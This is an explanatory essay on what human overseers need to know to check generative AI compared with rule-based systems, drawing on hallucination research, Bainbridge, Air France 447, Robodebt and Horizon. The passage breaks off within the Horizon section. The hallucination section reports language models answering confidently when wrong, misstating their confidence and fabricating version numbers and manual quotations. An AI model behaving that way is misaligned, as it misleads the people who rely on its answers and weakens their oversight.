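# Supervising generative AI and supervising rule-based automation: what human overseers need to know

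## Rule-based machines, generative models and what it means to supervise them

When an organisation hands work to a machine, it usually keeps a person responsible for the result. This overseer should notice when the system's output is wrong, and then correct it or stop it. For most of the history of office computing, overseers dealt with rule-based automation, such as payroll programs and tax calculators. These systems apply explicit, written rules, so anyone who has the rules and the input can in principle work out the correct output. Since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, many overseers have also had to deal with generative models. A generative model produces new text, code or images after training on many examples, and no written rule determines its correct output.

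A common claim is that anyone who can follow the procedure can check a rule-based system, whereas checking a generative model's work takes knowledge of the subject, such as knowledge of the law for an AI-drafted legal brief. Relins and Birks (2026) come close to this position in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, a preprint about policing. They argue that a checker can verify a database query or a spreadsheet formula by tracing the program's logic, but that open-ended analysis from a language model has no agreed standard of correctness to check it against. In *Ascertaining Learning*, Osano (2026) makes a more conditional claim about university mathematics, that some oversight of AI output is limited and takes little effort, while some requires nearly the competence needed to construct the work. This leaves room for generated work that a novice can check.

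The question of what overseers need to know now extends well beyond professional inspectors. Providers of chat products warn that the system can make mistakes and advise customers to check its answers. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that this blurs the line between user and overseer. Customers who take on this role have not been selected for their knowledge.

### One refund, two machines

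An imaginary shop refunds the full price of goods returned within 30 days of delivery, 80% from day 31 to day 60, and nothing after that. A customer returns an £80 coat on day 41. The refund program subtracts the delivery date from the return date, finds the right band, and multiplies £80 by 0.8 to get a refund of £64.

The policy serves here as a specification, a statement of correct output that is precise enough to check against. To check the refund, an overseer needs the policy, two dates and a calculator. She doesn't have to repeat the sum for every customer, because a rule audit, which means checking the rule behind the system once, shows how the system treats every case the rule covers. If the programmer counted the 30 days from dispatch instead of delivery, one well-chosen test order will expose the mistake, and one correction will fix every later refund.

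Now suppose the shop gives a language model the policy, the order record and the customer's email, and asks for a decision letter. The customer's email says that the zip broke in the second week and that she was in hospital until recently. The draft is in good English and contains a line of sympathy, an offer of £64, and a statement that her legal right to a full refund for faulty goods lapsed after 30 days.

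The overseer can still check the £64, and mechanical checks, which a program or an untrained person can carry out, will also confirm the name and the order number. But the policy does not settle whether the sentence about legal rights is true. The answer may vary by country, and nothing on the page shows that she ought to look it up. She may also miss what the draft leaves out, such as an offer to repair the zip. Relins and Birks describe this kind of problem when they write that "no single element need be wrong for the whole to mislead".

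Naito (2026) observes in *Flow-by-Flow* that someone who reads a thermometer knows in advance that the reading is a temperature, but someone who reads generated text must first decide whether a passage is a factual report, an inference, an opinion or a calculation, because each is judged by a different standard. Naito calls this step triage. The account is theoretical and includes no measurements of reviewers at work, but it is supported on a small scale by the refund letter, which presents a sum, a legal assertion and a courtesy in the same even tone.

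One good letter is also weak evidence that the next will be good, since a different email will produce different sentences. The shop could have someone qualified mark a sample of letters to learn how often they go wrong. To find out which ones are wrong, it needs case-by-case review, in which a person reads each output and judges whether it is right. This may cost as much as the machine saved. For the legal sentence, the reader also needs domain judgement, which is the ability to tell whether a piece of work is right where no written rule settles it. People gain this ability through training and practice in a field.

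The shop could let the program calculate the refund and have the model write only the words around it. There would then still be a specification for the £64, but not for the rest of the letter. The lack of a standard therefore seems to belong to particular parts of particular outputs, although Relins and Birks write as if it belonged to the technology as a whole.

### Determinism and specification

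Predictability is the wrong way to distinguish AI from old software. People often say that old software gives the same answer every time and AI does not, which is roughly true of the products most people use.

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it selects one and adds it to the text. A setting called temperature controls how random the selection is. At temperature zero, the software always selects the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer.

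In practice, a generative model may not give the same answer to the same request, even at temperature zero. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by Thinking Machines in September 2025, describes an experiment in which a large open model received the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and gave 80 different answers. All of them were identical for the first 102 tokens and then differed on Feynman's birthplace, with "Queens, New York" in 992 answers and "New York City" in eight. The differences arose from the server's workload. Servers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round as they add, a different order can give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes which of two closely ranked tokens the model picks. When Thinking Machines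 made the order of operations independent of the batch, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The repaired system is deterministic, but it has no more of a specification than it had before. Both birthplaces happen to be true, since Queens is part of New York City. If the most probable continuation had been "Boston", the repaired system would have produced "Boston" a thousand times. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) formally define a deterministic system as one that, given the same model, configuration, prompt and starting state, computes bit-for-bit identical numbers at every position of the output. They then built an engine that passed all 5,488 of their comparisons. They note that their definition is not a specification of functional correctness, because a system could satisfy it and still compute something other than what the model's design calls for. Even a system that computes what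 the design calls for can produce a false sentence.

A system can also be unpredictable and still have a specification to check its results against. Nobody, including its programmers, can foresee everything that a tax system with thousands of interacting rules will do. But when a taxpayer disputes a bill, a patient official can work through the rules for that case and arrive at the figure the program should have produced. A lottery program is designed to give a different result at every draw, but its specification still requires that every ticket have the same chance.

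Statistical classifiers fall between rule-based machines and generative models. A credit score, for example, comes from a model that has learned from past loans which features of an applicant tend to go with default. Nobody wrote the rule, and if a borrower scored at "12% risk" repays, nobody can establish whether that score was right. But the lender can take several thousand past borrowers with scores near 12% and count the defaults. If about 12% of them defaulted, the score is well calibrated. An auditor can do this count without having worked as a loan officer. Relins and Birks point out that such a system can err badly, but the meaning of "right" stays fixed because its builders settled it when they defined the task. The credit score therefore has a specification across many cases but not for a single case, while the open parts of the refund letter have no specification at either level.

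### Why generated errors read well

A language model acquires most of its ability in pretraining, when developers train it to predict the next token in an enormous body of text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, explain why this produces fluent falsehoods even when the training text contains no errors. The model learns spelling and grammar because they follow patterns that recur throughout the text, but a birthday that appears in a single obituary follows no pattern. The model can learn how to write a sentence about a birthday from text about other people, but it has almost nothing from which to learn this particular date.

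Their proof goes through a simpler task, sorting responses into valid and invalid. Any language model can serve as such a sorter, if one counts the responses to which it gives a high enough probability as "valid". Leaving out some correction terms, they show that

error rate of generated text ≳ 2 × error rate at sorting valid from invalid responses.

When facts are arbitrary, a model can't reliably sort true statements from false ones, and its error rate on those facts should be at least roughly the share that appear exactly once in training. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely miss country capitals, which appear many times.

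Later stages of training reduce these errors, and Kalai and colleagues accept that error rates have fallen substantially since the early models. They attribute the remaining errors largely to how benchmarks are scored. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores a tenth of a point on average, while "I don't know" always scores zero. On SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three quarters wrong. Its accuracy was still slightly higher than that of GPT-5-mini, which abstained often and made far fewer errors.

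The same paper tests overconfidence more directly. The researchers told four leading models of late 2025 the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of three points per error, answering improves the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds 75%. All four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, draws the hopeful conclusion that hallucinations are not inevitable, because a model can abstain. That is fair in principle, but the overseer has to supervise the model she has, which may not abstain when it should.

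The overseer most needs to know what a generative model's mistakes look like. When researchers asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for, one answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" and another named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange. Both answers were wrong but had the form of a correct answer. A mistake whose form gives no sign that anything is wrong is called a plausible error. Larger models' mistakes are not necessarily easier to spot. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a benchmark of invented code and documentation, the largest models' fabrications included version numbers, quotations from vendor manuals and troubleshooting tables. Asking a model how sure it is offers limited help, because *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) found that the confidence models report does not reliably separate their correct answers from their false ones.

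Osano contrasts generative AI with a pocket calculator, which is reliable within its domain and gives no answer outside it. A calculator cannot write a sentence about a customer's legal rights, so nobody has to check one.

### What an overseer may need to know

The refund case already calls on three sorts of knowledge, which discussions of "expertise" tend to run together.

Knowledge of the machine covers how the system works and how it tends to fail. A language model, for example, is more likely to invent a detail about an obscure subject than about a famous one. Knowledge of the procedure covers the organisation's own rules, such as the returns policy, which refunds need a manager's signature and how to stop a letter before it goes out. Domain judgement, in this case, is mostly a grasp of consumer law and enough experience of complaints to know which details matter. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*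 (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) warns that "judgement" can mean either deciding what one wants or being able to evaluate what one gets. Domain judgement is the second. The shop's owner can do the first, such as deciding how generous to be, without knowing any law.

With these apart, the claim divides into two parts that actual cases can test:

1. Rule-based automation did not need domain judgement from its overseers.
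2. Domain judgement is enough to catch the errors of generative models.

The refund program seems to support the first, since its overseer managed with only the policy and a calculator. But suppose the law where she works entitles the buyer of a faulty coat to a full refund on day 41. Then the program's £64 refund was wrong, even though it followed the policy exactly and the rule audit found no error. To notice the mistake, an overseer would have to know consumer law as well as the procedure. Writing about automated industrial plants in 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge also raised the possibility that the cases a machine leaves to people are the hard ones.

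The second part assumes that an expert who could spot an error will spot it. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, casts doubt on this. Fluent prose may make the bias worse, as Naito cites research in which people tended to judge text true when it was easy to process. Margondai and colleagues describe a 2022 study in which recruiters with a higher-quality AI evaluated résumés less carefully, and performed worse, than recruiters whose AI was deliberately imperfect. This is a single study of hiring, and the recruiters were not checking generated prose, but it shows that people who know their field can do worse with a better machine. An expert may also lack the other kinds of knowledge. For example, a lawyer can know a branch of law thoroughly and never suspect that a machine would make up a case.

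## Control rooms and cockpits, where automation already needed experts

Autopilots and chemical plant controllers apply written rules, as the refund program does, but airlines and plant owners have them supervised by people who know more than the rules. The classic explanation comes from Bainbridge (1983), in a paper about process plants with some examples from flight decks. *Ironies of Automation* argues that the more advanced a control system is, the more may depend on its human operator.

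### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote that designers may regard human operators as unreliable and try to replace them with automation. The operators are then left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate. They also have to monitor the automatic system and, when it goes wrong, either take over or call someone more experienced.

Taking over from automation requires skill at the controls, which fades without use. Experienced operators bring a plant smoothly to a new level of output with few adjustments, while a novice makes the output swing back and forth around the target. Experienced operators who have only watched for a long time may have become novices again. When they take over, they may be unable to tell whether a strange reading comes from a fault or from their own clumsy correction. They are also likely to take over only when something is already wrong, which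 calls for more skill than usual.

The operator also has to diagnose the fault. Bainbridge argued that people can recall their knowledge of a process quickly only if they use it often, and that they acquire it by acting and seeing the result. They retain little from classroom teaching without practice. She reported a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Even a skilled person needs time to find out what the plant is doing. Manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it, but someone responding to an alarm does not have that time.

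Bainbridge thought that people were bad at monitoring. She cited research on vigilance, or how well people watch for rare events, particularly work Norman Mackworth published in 1950. On her reading, even a highly motivated person cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but it is unclear who would notice a broken alarm. A traditional way to keep operators attentive is to make them log the readings, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

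The refund program's overseer could check its sum with a calculator. Bainbridge next argued that a plant controller may take more variables into account than a person can, and decide faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions are "acceptable". She asked which decisions he should accept if the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, and she called the task impossible. That seems too strong for many cases, since an operator who could not calculate the best valve setting may still see that a tank is about to overflow. But he needs to understand the process to see this, and he can't learn that from the controller's rules.

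Automatic control can also hide a fault. If a pipe leaks slowly, a controller may hold the pressure steady by pumping harder, and the gauge will look normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge therefore wrote that automatic systems "should fail obviously". She also doubted that written procedures could cover every case, and found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on their intelligence. She argued that the most successful systems may need the most investment in training, because their operators get the least practice.

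### Air France flight 447

Bainbridge based her argument on other people's studies and ran no experiment of her own. Much of what she described occurred on 1 June 2009, when an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigator, reconstructed the flight in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012).

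The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were in the cockpit. The aircraft was cruising on autopilot at about 35,000 feet when ice crystals probably blocked its Pitot probes, the small tubes that measure airspeed. The measured speeds no longer agreed, and the autopilot disconnected with a loud alarm. The automatic thrust control also disconnected, and the flight controls switched to alternate law, a mode in which the computers no longer protect the aircraft against a stall. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

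The co-pilot at the controls raised the nose instead. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a stall warning began and lasted 54 seconds. Neither pilot mentioned it. When the captain returned, about a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet per minute. It hit the sea less than three minutes later. The original fault had cleared within about a minute, and the engines worked normally throughout. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

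The automation met Bainbridge's standard of failing obviously in one respect, because an alarm made it clear that the autopilot was off. The reason was much harder to find. The computers had detected the disagreement between the speeds, but they displayed no message about it. The screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and the list changed rapidly. Another alert sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the long stall warning. On the pilots' main displays, the guidance bars that show which way to steer disappeared and reappeared, and at times indicated that the nose should go up.

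The stall warning also followed a rule that made it misleading. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers treated their measurements of the wing's angle to the air as invalid, which stopped the warning even though the aircraft was deep in the stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measurements became valid and the warning started again, so the correct action seemed to cause the stall. At least twice, he responded by raising the nose.

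To understand what was happening, the crew needed domain judgement and knowledge of both the machine and the procedure. They had to know which protections alternate law removed, and the BEA thought that the pilot at the controls may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall. They also had to recall the procedure for unreliable airspeed. Both co-pilots had practised it in a simulator a few months earlier, but without the many messages they faced on the night, and neither called for it during the flight.

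Domain judgement here meant understanding flight at high altitude, where the margin between normal cruise and a stall is small and a steep climb quickly reduces speed. Air France's manual explained this in 38 pages, and the BEA thought that really understanding it could have helped the pilots considerably. But the co-pilots had no training in flying by hand at high altitude. They practised stalls in the simulator at about 10,000 feet, and they knew the warning was coming.

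These two pilots, with 6,547 and 2,936 flying hours, were not obviously weak. The BEA found that other crews who lost their speed readings had also not used the procedure and had doubted the stall warning. Missing knowledge may not have been the only cause of the accident, because the BEA also criticised the design of the warnings and stressed the effect of surprise. Still, someone who knew only the autopilot's rules would probably not have done better.

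### Which skills fade

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working airline pilots, who averaged 17,844 flying hours, in a Boeing 747-400 simulator. A 1971 experiment suggested which skills might have declined. After four months without flying, its participants could still scan instruments and work the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

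The 747 pilots had also kept their manual flying skills. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the guidance bars off. Yet when the 16 flew an arrival that way, they strayed from one of 48 assigned courses, seven of 48 speeds and five of 48 altitudes. With full automation, they strayed from no courses, four speeds and one altitude. The differences were not statistically significant, although a modest difference could easily go undetected in a sample of 16.

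They did worse when they had to navigate without the flight management computer, which normally follows the route for them. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the old-fashioned radio beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But seven misjudged the point where they had to abandon the landing, six then flew the wrong heading, and three descended below the minimum height. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error of this kind. Casner told Inside Science that building and updating a mental picture of the flight was "flat-out intellectual work".

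The researchers also switched off the system that announces instrument failures, without telling the pilots, and introduced three faults.

| Fault | Pilots who remarked on a problem | Pilots who cross-checked other instruments | Pilots who diagnosed it | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 100% | 69% | 81% | 75% left their assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 94% | 63% | 56% | 38% left their assigned heading |
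| All airspeeds wrong | 100% | 94% | 94% | 94% triggered the stall warning |

Nearly all the pilots noticed that something was wrong, but many did not find out what. The airspeed fault resembled the one on flight 447, except that here the false speeds agreed with one another. These pilots responded better than the Air France crew: 14 of the 16 lowered the nose at the first stall warning. But half the pilots set off the warning four or more times, and one set it off 13 times. Pilots who said they sometimes practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better than the others, perhaps because such practice covers only a few familiar failures.

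About every two minutes, except during the faults, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, their thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 6.9% when they flew entirely by hand. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their cognitive skills if they follow along while the computer flies. Their data fit this explanation but can't establish it, because weaker pilots may daydream more. The study also had no comparison group of pilots who had flown without automation, so it could not measure how much skill anyone had lost.

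### When the expertise is needed

Overseers of rule-based automation in cockpits and control rooms did need domain judgement, and auditing the rules would not have removed that need. An audit would have confirmed that the A330's autopilot disconnects as designed when the measured speeds disagree, but this leaves the pilots to handle the problem. The airline had a written procedure for what to do next, but the pilots had to recognise the situation before they could look it up.

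However, the need for expertise varies greatly during operation. On an ordinary flight, the crew checks the computer's course against a chart and its descent point against their own rough calculation. In a plant, the operator may check a reading against a target on the display. These checks take training, but the crew or operator has a definite reference to use. Deep knowledge becomes critical when people have to take over from the automation, which an alarm or a disconnection usually signals.

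### From cockpits to generated text

Two papers extend Bainbridge's argument to AI. In *Ironies of Generative AI*, Simkute, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2024) ask why many studies find that people lose productivity when they use generative AI. They give four reasons: users move from producing work to evaluating it, their workflows change in unhelpful ways, they are interrupted, and automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. In *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, Endsley (2023) considers AI more broadly and argues that Bainbridge's warnings still apply. Endsley also argues that AI adds difficulties of its own, because people struggle to understand it, judge its reliability, and see its limitations and biases, which can bias their own decisions.

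The closest parallel is the move from producing work to evaluating it. Bainbridge mentions a study in which computer assistance made performance worse, because the operator made the decisions anyway and checking the computer added to his workload. A lawyer who must research a question afresh to check a generated answer is in much the same position.

The parallel between automation and generative AI is plausible but less secure when it comes to fading skills. Margondai and colleagues call aviation the best-established template for such losses, and regard it as an open question whether generative AI causes them. The study of doctors they discuss concerns AI that helps detect growths during colonoscopies, not generative AI. They also cite two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills.

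The parallel with generative AI does not extend to alarms. An engineer can build an alarm only by defining what counts as abnormal, such as two speeds that disagree or a pressure outside its range. Nobody has such a rule for the open parts of a generated text, so no alarm will sound if the refund letter's sentence about legal rights is false. The overseer therefore has to apply her knowledge of the law to every letter, whereas a pilot needs his deepest knowledge only rarely, and usually with some warning. Casner's experiment gives some idea of how experts manage without an alarm. With the warnings off, three quarters of the pilots followed a faulty altimeter away from their assigned altitude, although the cockpit had a working one.

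Bainbridge's operator judges only whether a decision is "acceptable" because he has no time to work through the rules. Engineers can work through them later. The BEA's investigators, for example, compared the recorded flight with a simulation and established that the control surfaces had moved as the pilots commanded. When a model writes a paragraph of legal advice, there are no such rules to work through, so a knowledgeable reader's judgement remains the main check however much time she has.

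Vigilance may at first be less of a problem with generated text, because frequent mistakes give readers a reason to stay alert. But Bainbridge warned that operators stop monitoring automation effectively once it has worked acceptably for a long time, so readers could become less alert as models improve. She also rejected the idea of keeping operators alert by making the computer fail more often on purpose, because they would then stop trusting it.

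A reader of generated text has much more time to think than a pilot in an emergency. Bainbridge observed that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not under time pressure. The crew of flight 447 had less than a minute before the aircraft left the range in which it could fly safely. The shop's overseer can put the letter aside and look up the law, so she may need less knowledge than the pilot, provided she suspects there is something to look up.

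## Robodebt and Post Office Horizon, rule-based systems whose errors looked correct

Rule-based systems, like generative models, can make plausible errors. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, demanded money from people who owed nothing. Horizon, the accounting system in British post offices, showed losses that had never happened. In both cases the false figures looked the same as true ones, and no alarm sounded, whereas the crew of flight 447 heard one when the autopilot disconnected.

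### A false debt from a correct sum

Australian law sets many welfare benefits fortnight by fortnight, so that people get help in any fortnight when they earn nothing. Recipients declared their earnings for each fortnight to the Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits. The tax office had figures from employers, but these could be a single total for the whole year.

Robodebt automatically compared the income a recipient had reported with the total her employer had reported. If they differed, the department asked her to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or only confirmed the employer's total, the program averaged that total over the fortnights in the period the employer had given. It recorded an overpayment for each fortnight in which the average was too high for the benefit she had received.

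Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the other 13. She declares all of this truthfully. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the year, and averaging assigns A$1,000 to each of the 26 fortnights, including the 13 in which she earned nothing.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefit is A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. With no earnings, she was due the full A$500 she was paid, so she owes nothing. But the program uses earnings of A$1,000, which would have entitled her to only A$50. It therefore calculates an overpayment of A$450 in each of 13 fortnights, or A$5,850 in all. The scheme could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the demand to A$6,435.

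The arithmetic is correct at every step, and the 26 averaged amounts add up to A$26,000, which matches both her earnings and the tax office's record. Only the timing is wrong, and she would have had trouble finding that out because the debt notices did not explain the calculation.

### The checks that Robodebt removed

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. Its overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), describes how the department handled mismatches between tax and welfare records before Robodebt. Staff had long compared the two, but they treated a mismatch as a reason to look further. Each year they selected about 20,000 of the most suspicious files. A compliance officer read each file, contacted the recipient and, if that did not resolve the matter, required the employer to say what it had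 paid and when. Officers used income averaging only in limited circumstances, often with the recipient's agreement that the result matched their real income.

Robodebt treated the employer's total as the main evidence and left the recipient to disprove it, sometimes for earnings from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. To save money, the designers wanted recipients to have as little contact with staff as possible, and they deliberately left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters.

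The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. In September 2016 the scheme expanded from a trial with about 1,000 people to sending 20,000 letters a week. Pilots had shown that only about 40% of people made contact, so the department could have expected averaging to decide most cases. By late January 2017 the scheme had produced debts for 99,404 people, 76% of those in the online phase. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating and notifying these debts.

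The old officers may have had some domain judgement, such as a sense of which jobs have irregular hours, but most of their work was the simpler task of asking for missing facts before seeking repayment.

### Who saw the flaw, and how

In late 2014, before the scheme existed, the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, asked its in-house lawyers about income averaging. They replied that the legislation required the use of actual fortnightly income and that averaging might not be consistent with it. Separate policy advice warned that debts calculated this way might be wrong. The proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and stated that no change in the law was needed.

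Recipients could see the error without knowing any law. Deanna Amato, who later took the government to court, had worked full-time for the first half of a tax year and then stopped to study. She told the commission, in evidence that Austaxpolicy reproduces, that it was "really obvious" the department had averaged her income over the whole year. She only had to remember when she had worked. The Australian Council of Social Service, which represents welfare organisations, recognised the general problem from the many complaints that summer and wrote to the minister in December 2016 that averaging was producing inaccurate debts.

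Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears challenges to government decisions, asked whether an average was evidence that someone had been overpaid in a particular fortnight. According to The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary*, the commission counted 431 cases in which the tribunal was not satisfied that a debt calculated by averaging was accurate. In another 114, the tribunal accepted averaging without considering the law that might have made it unlawful. About a fifth of these decisions therefore went the wrong way, even though legally informed people made them. The department corrected the individual cases it lost and continued averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at this level, which made them easier to ignore.

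Experts also helped to keep the scheme going. In 2017 another in-house lawyer advised that the department could use averaging "as a last resort", but cited no legislation or case to support this. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, then examined the written business rules, which was close to a rule audit. He reported in April 2017 that they accurately reflected the legislation. Ministers cited his report for years as proof that the scheme was lawful.

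The Ombudsman had obtained the 2014 advice and asked how it fitted with the new advice, but the answer he got was false. In March 2026 Australia's National Anti-Corruption Commission, in its *Operation Myrtleford executive summary*, found that two of six people referred to it over Robodebt had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Both had misled people whose jobs put them in a position to catch the flaw. SBS reported that one had intentionally misled social services department officers who were preparing the 2015 budget submission, and the other had intentionally misled the Ombudsman.

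The scheme ended in court after two recipients sued in 2019. An outside law firm had already advised in a 2018 draft that averaging was not permissible, but the department never asked for a final version. After the recipients sued, the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, reached much the same conclusion. The government settled one of the two cases, Amato's, with a court declaration that averaged income could not establish a debt. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people, wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion, and settled a class action in November 2020.

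### Auditing the averaging rule

Robodebt would have passed an audit that only compared the program with its written rule, because the program correctly divided a total of A$26,000 by 26 fortnights to get A$1,000. An auditor would find the flaw by comparing the rule with the Social Security Act, which is based on what a person earned in each fortnight, not on her average earnings. For the woman who lost her job, the rule gives A$1,000 a fortnight even for the time she was out of work and earned nothing.

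One such example is enough to show that the rule is unsound, because an average does not contain the information the Act requires. Thirteen fortnights at A$2,000 and 26 fortnights at A$1,000 give the same total, so the total cannot show which of them happened. The program's result was therefore a guess even when it was correct. The Solicitor-General's advice allowed averaging only where other evidence showed that the person had earned a steady income over exactly the period the employer reported. The audit shows that every debt based on averaging alone was unsupported, without anyone opening a file, and it takes little work relative to the hundreds of thousands of decisions it covers.

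A statistician could also have reached the practical conclusion by checking how often incomes are steady. Peter Whiteford, a social policy researcher, did this for the royal commission and summarised his results in Austaxpolicy. Among benefit recipients with earnings, the share whose income was stable over the year was less than 3% for youth payments, about 5% for unemployment and student payments, and between 5% and 10% for payments to parents. Most of the others had large swings, and more than 80% had periods when their fortnightly income was over A$200 above or below their average. The rule's central assumption of steady income therefore failed for nearly everyone it could apply to. These figures do not measure how many debts were false, since someone with an uneven income may also have been overpaid.

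Terry Dwyer, a former senior government adviser on tax and income security, wrote in a comment on Whiteford's article that less than 15 minutes with the legislation is enough to see that the relevant period is a fortnight. He was writing in hindsight and knew which law to open, but his estimate seems roughly right. An auditor had to know that the Act took precedence over the business rules, but once she had found the passage, she needed little judgement to apply it.

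The audit could not establish what anyone owed, because that would have required payslips. It also would not have found the programming faults the commission describes, such as deleted records of declared income, or earnings counted twice because an employer's name was recorded in two different ways.

Outsiders can audit a rule only if they can read it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that government publish its business rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine, and that it consider establishing a body to audit automated decisions. Progress has been slow. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that, in a review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four disclosed that they did so.

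### How Horizon created shortfalls

Horizon's faults were of a different kind. The Post Office introduced the system, supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in 1999. Sub-postmasters, who ran local branches, recorded their transactions on it. Horizon then used ordinary bookkeeping to calculate how much cash each branch should hold, adding what came in to the starting cash and subtracting what went out.

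A hypothetical branch starts the day with £5,000, receives a delivery of £8,000 in notes, takes £3,000 from customers and pays out £6,000, so it should have £10,000 in the till. The screen freezes as the sub-postmaster confirms the delivery, and Horizon records it twice. Horizon now calculates that the till should hold £18,000. She counts £10,000, and the screen shows a shortfall of £8,000, as it would if she had stolen the money.

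A delivery note might settle this invented case, but a real branch handled many small transactions. A sub-postmaster who suspected a fault had to find a recorded transaction that had never happened, or a real one that was missing from the records. She could prove how much cash was in her till, but to prove that Horizon's figure was wrong she needed the detailed electronic records and some knowledge of the system's known faults. She depended for both on the organisations that were accusing her or defending the software.

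Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chairs the public inquiry into the Horizon scandal, published the first volume of his report in July 2025. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* reports his findings that Fujitsu employees knew the system had bugs and that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original version could make errors. Yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate", according to a passage quoted in Eastern Eye's *Post Office scandal linked to 13 suicides, says inquiry*.

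About 1,000 people were prosecuted over the shortfalls between 2000 and 2013, and all but 50 to 60 were convicted. About 236 went to prison. The inquiry heard that 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal. Others repaid money they had never taken, and thousands lost their contracts or were wrongly suspended.

### The presumption that computers work

English law made Horizon even harder to challenge. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal case to prove that the computer was working properly. Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* explains that this became difficult as computer evidence grew more common. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, reviewed the rule in 1997, and Parliament later repealed it. Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was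 working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not.

According to the Expert Witness Institute, a defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the side relying on it then has to prove that it worked. But to show this, a sub-postmaster needed evidence from inside Horizon. The presumption is reasonable for a machine whose failures are obvious, such as a stopped clock, but works badly for software that calculates nearly everything correctly and occasionally wrongly adds a transaction.

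Reform has been under discussion since at least 2020. That November, lawyers and computing experts sent the Ministry of Justice a paper it had requested, which the Institute of Advanced Legal Studies published as *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). In January 2025 the ministry issued *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a call for evidence on whether to change the law. In its press release, the ministry suggested that changing the presumption would make the side supplying digital evidence do more to show that the evidence could withstand scrutiny. In September 2026 the ministry still listed the call only as closed, and the government does not appear to have responded.

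Restoring the old section 69 might not have helped the sub-postmasters much. Horizon's faults were intermittent and part of its normal operation, so a witness could truthfully have said that it was working normally. Probable Futures, a group of academics who responded to the ministry, considered both the old rule and the present one outdated, and pointed out that courts now also receive output from systems that deal in probabilities. For a bookkeeping program, courts would benefit more from knowing about recorded faults and how they might have affected the branch in question.

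### Tracing Horizon's faults

An audit of Horizon's bookkeeping rule would have found no errors, because adding receipts and subtracting payments is the right way to work out a cash balance. But the program did not always follow that rule. A programmer could in principle have found each bug by reading the code, but some faults appear only when unusual events coincide, such as a connection failing in the middle of a transfer.

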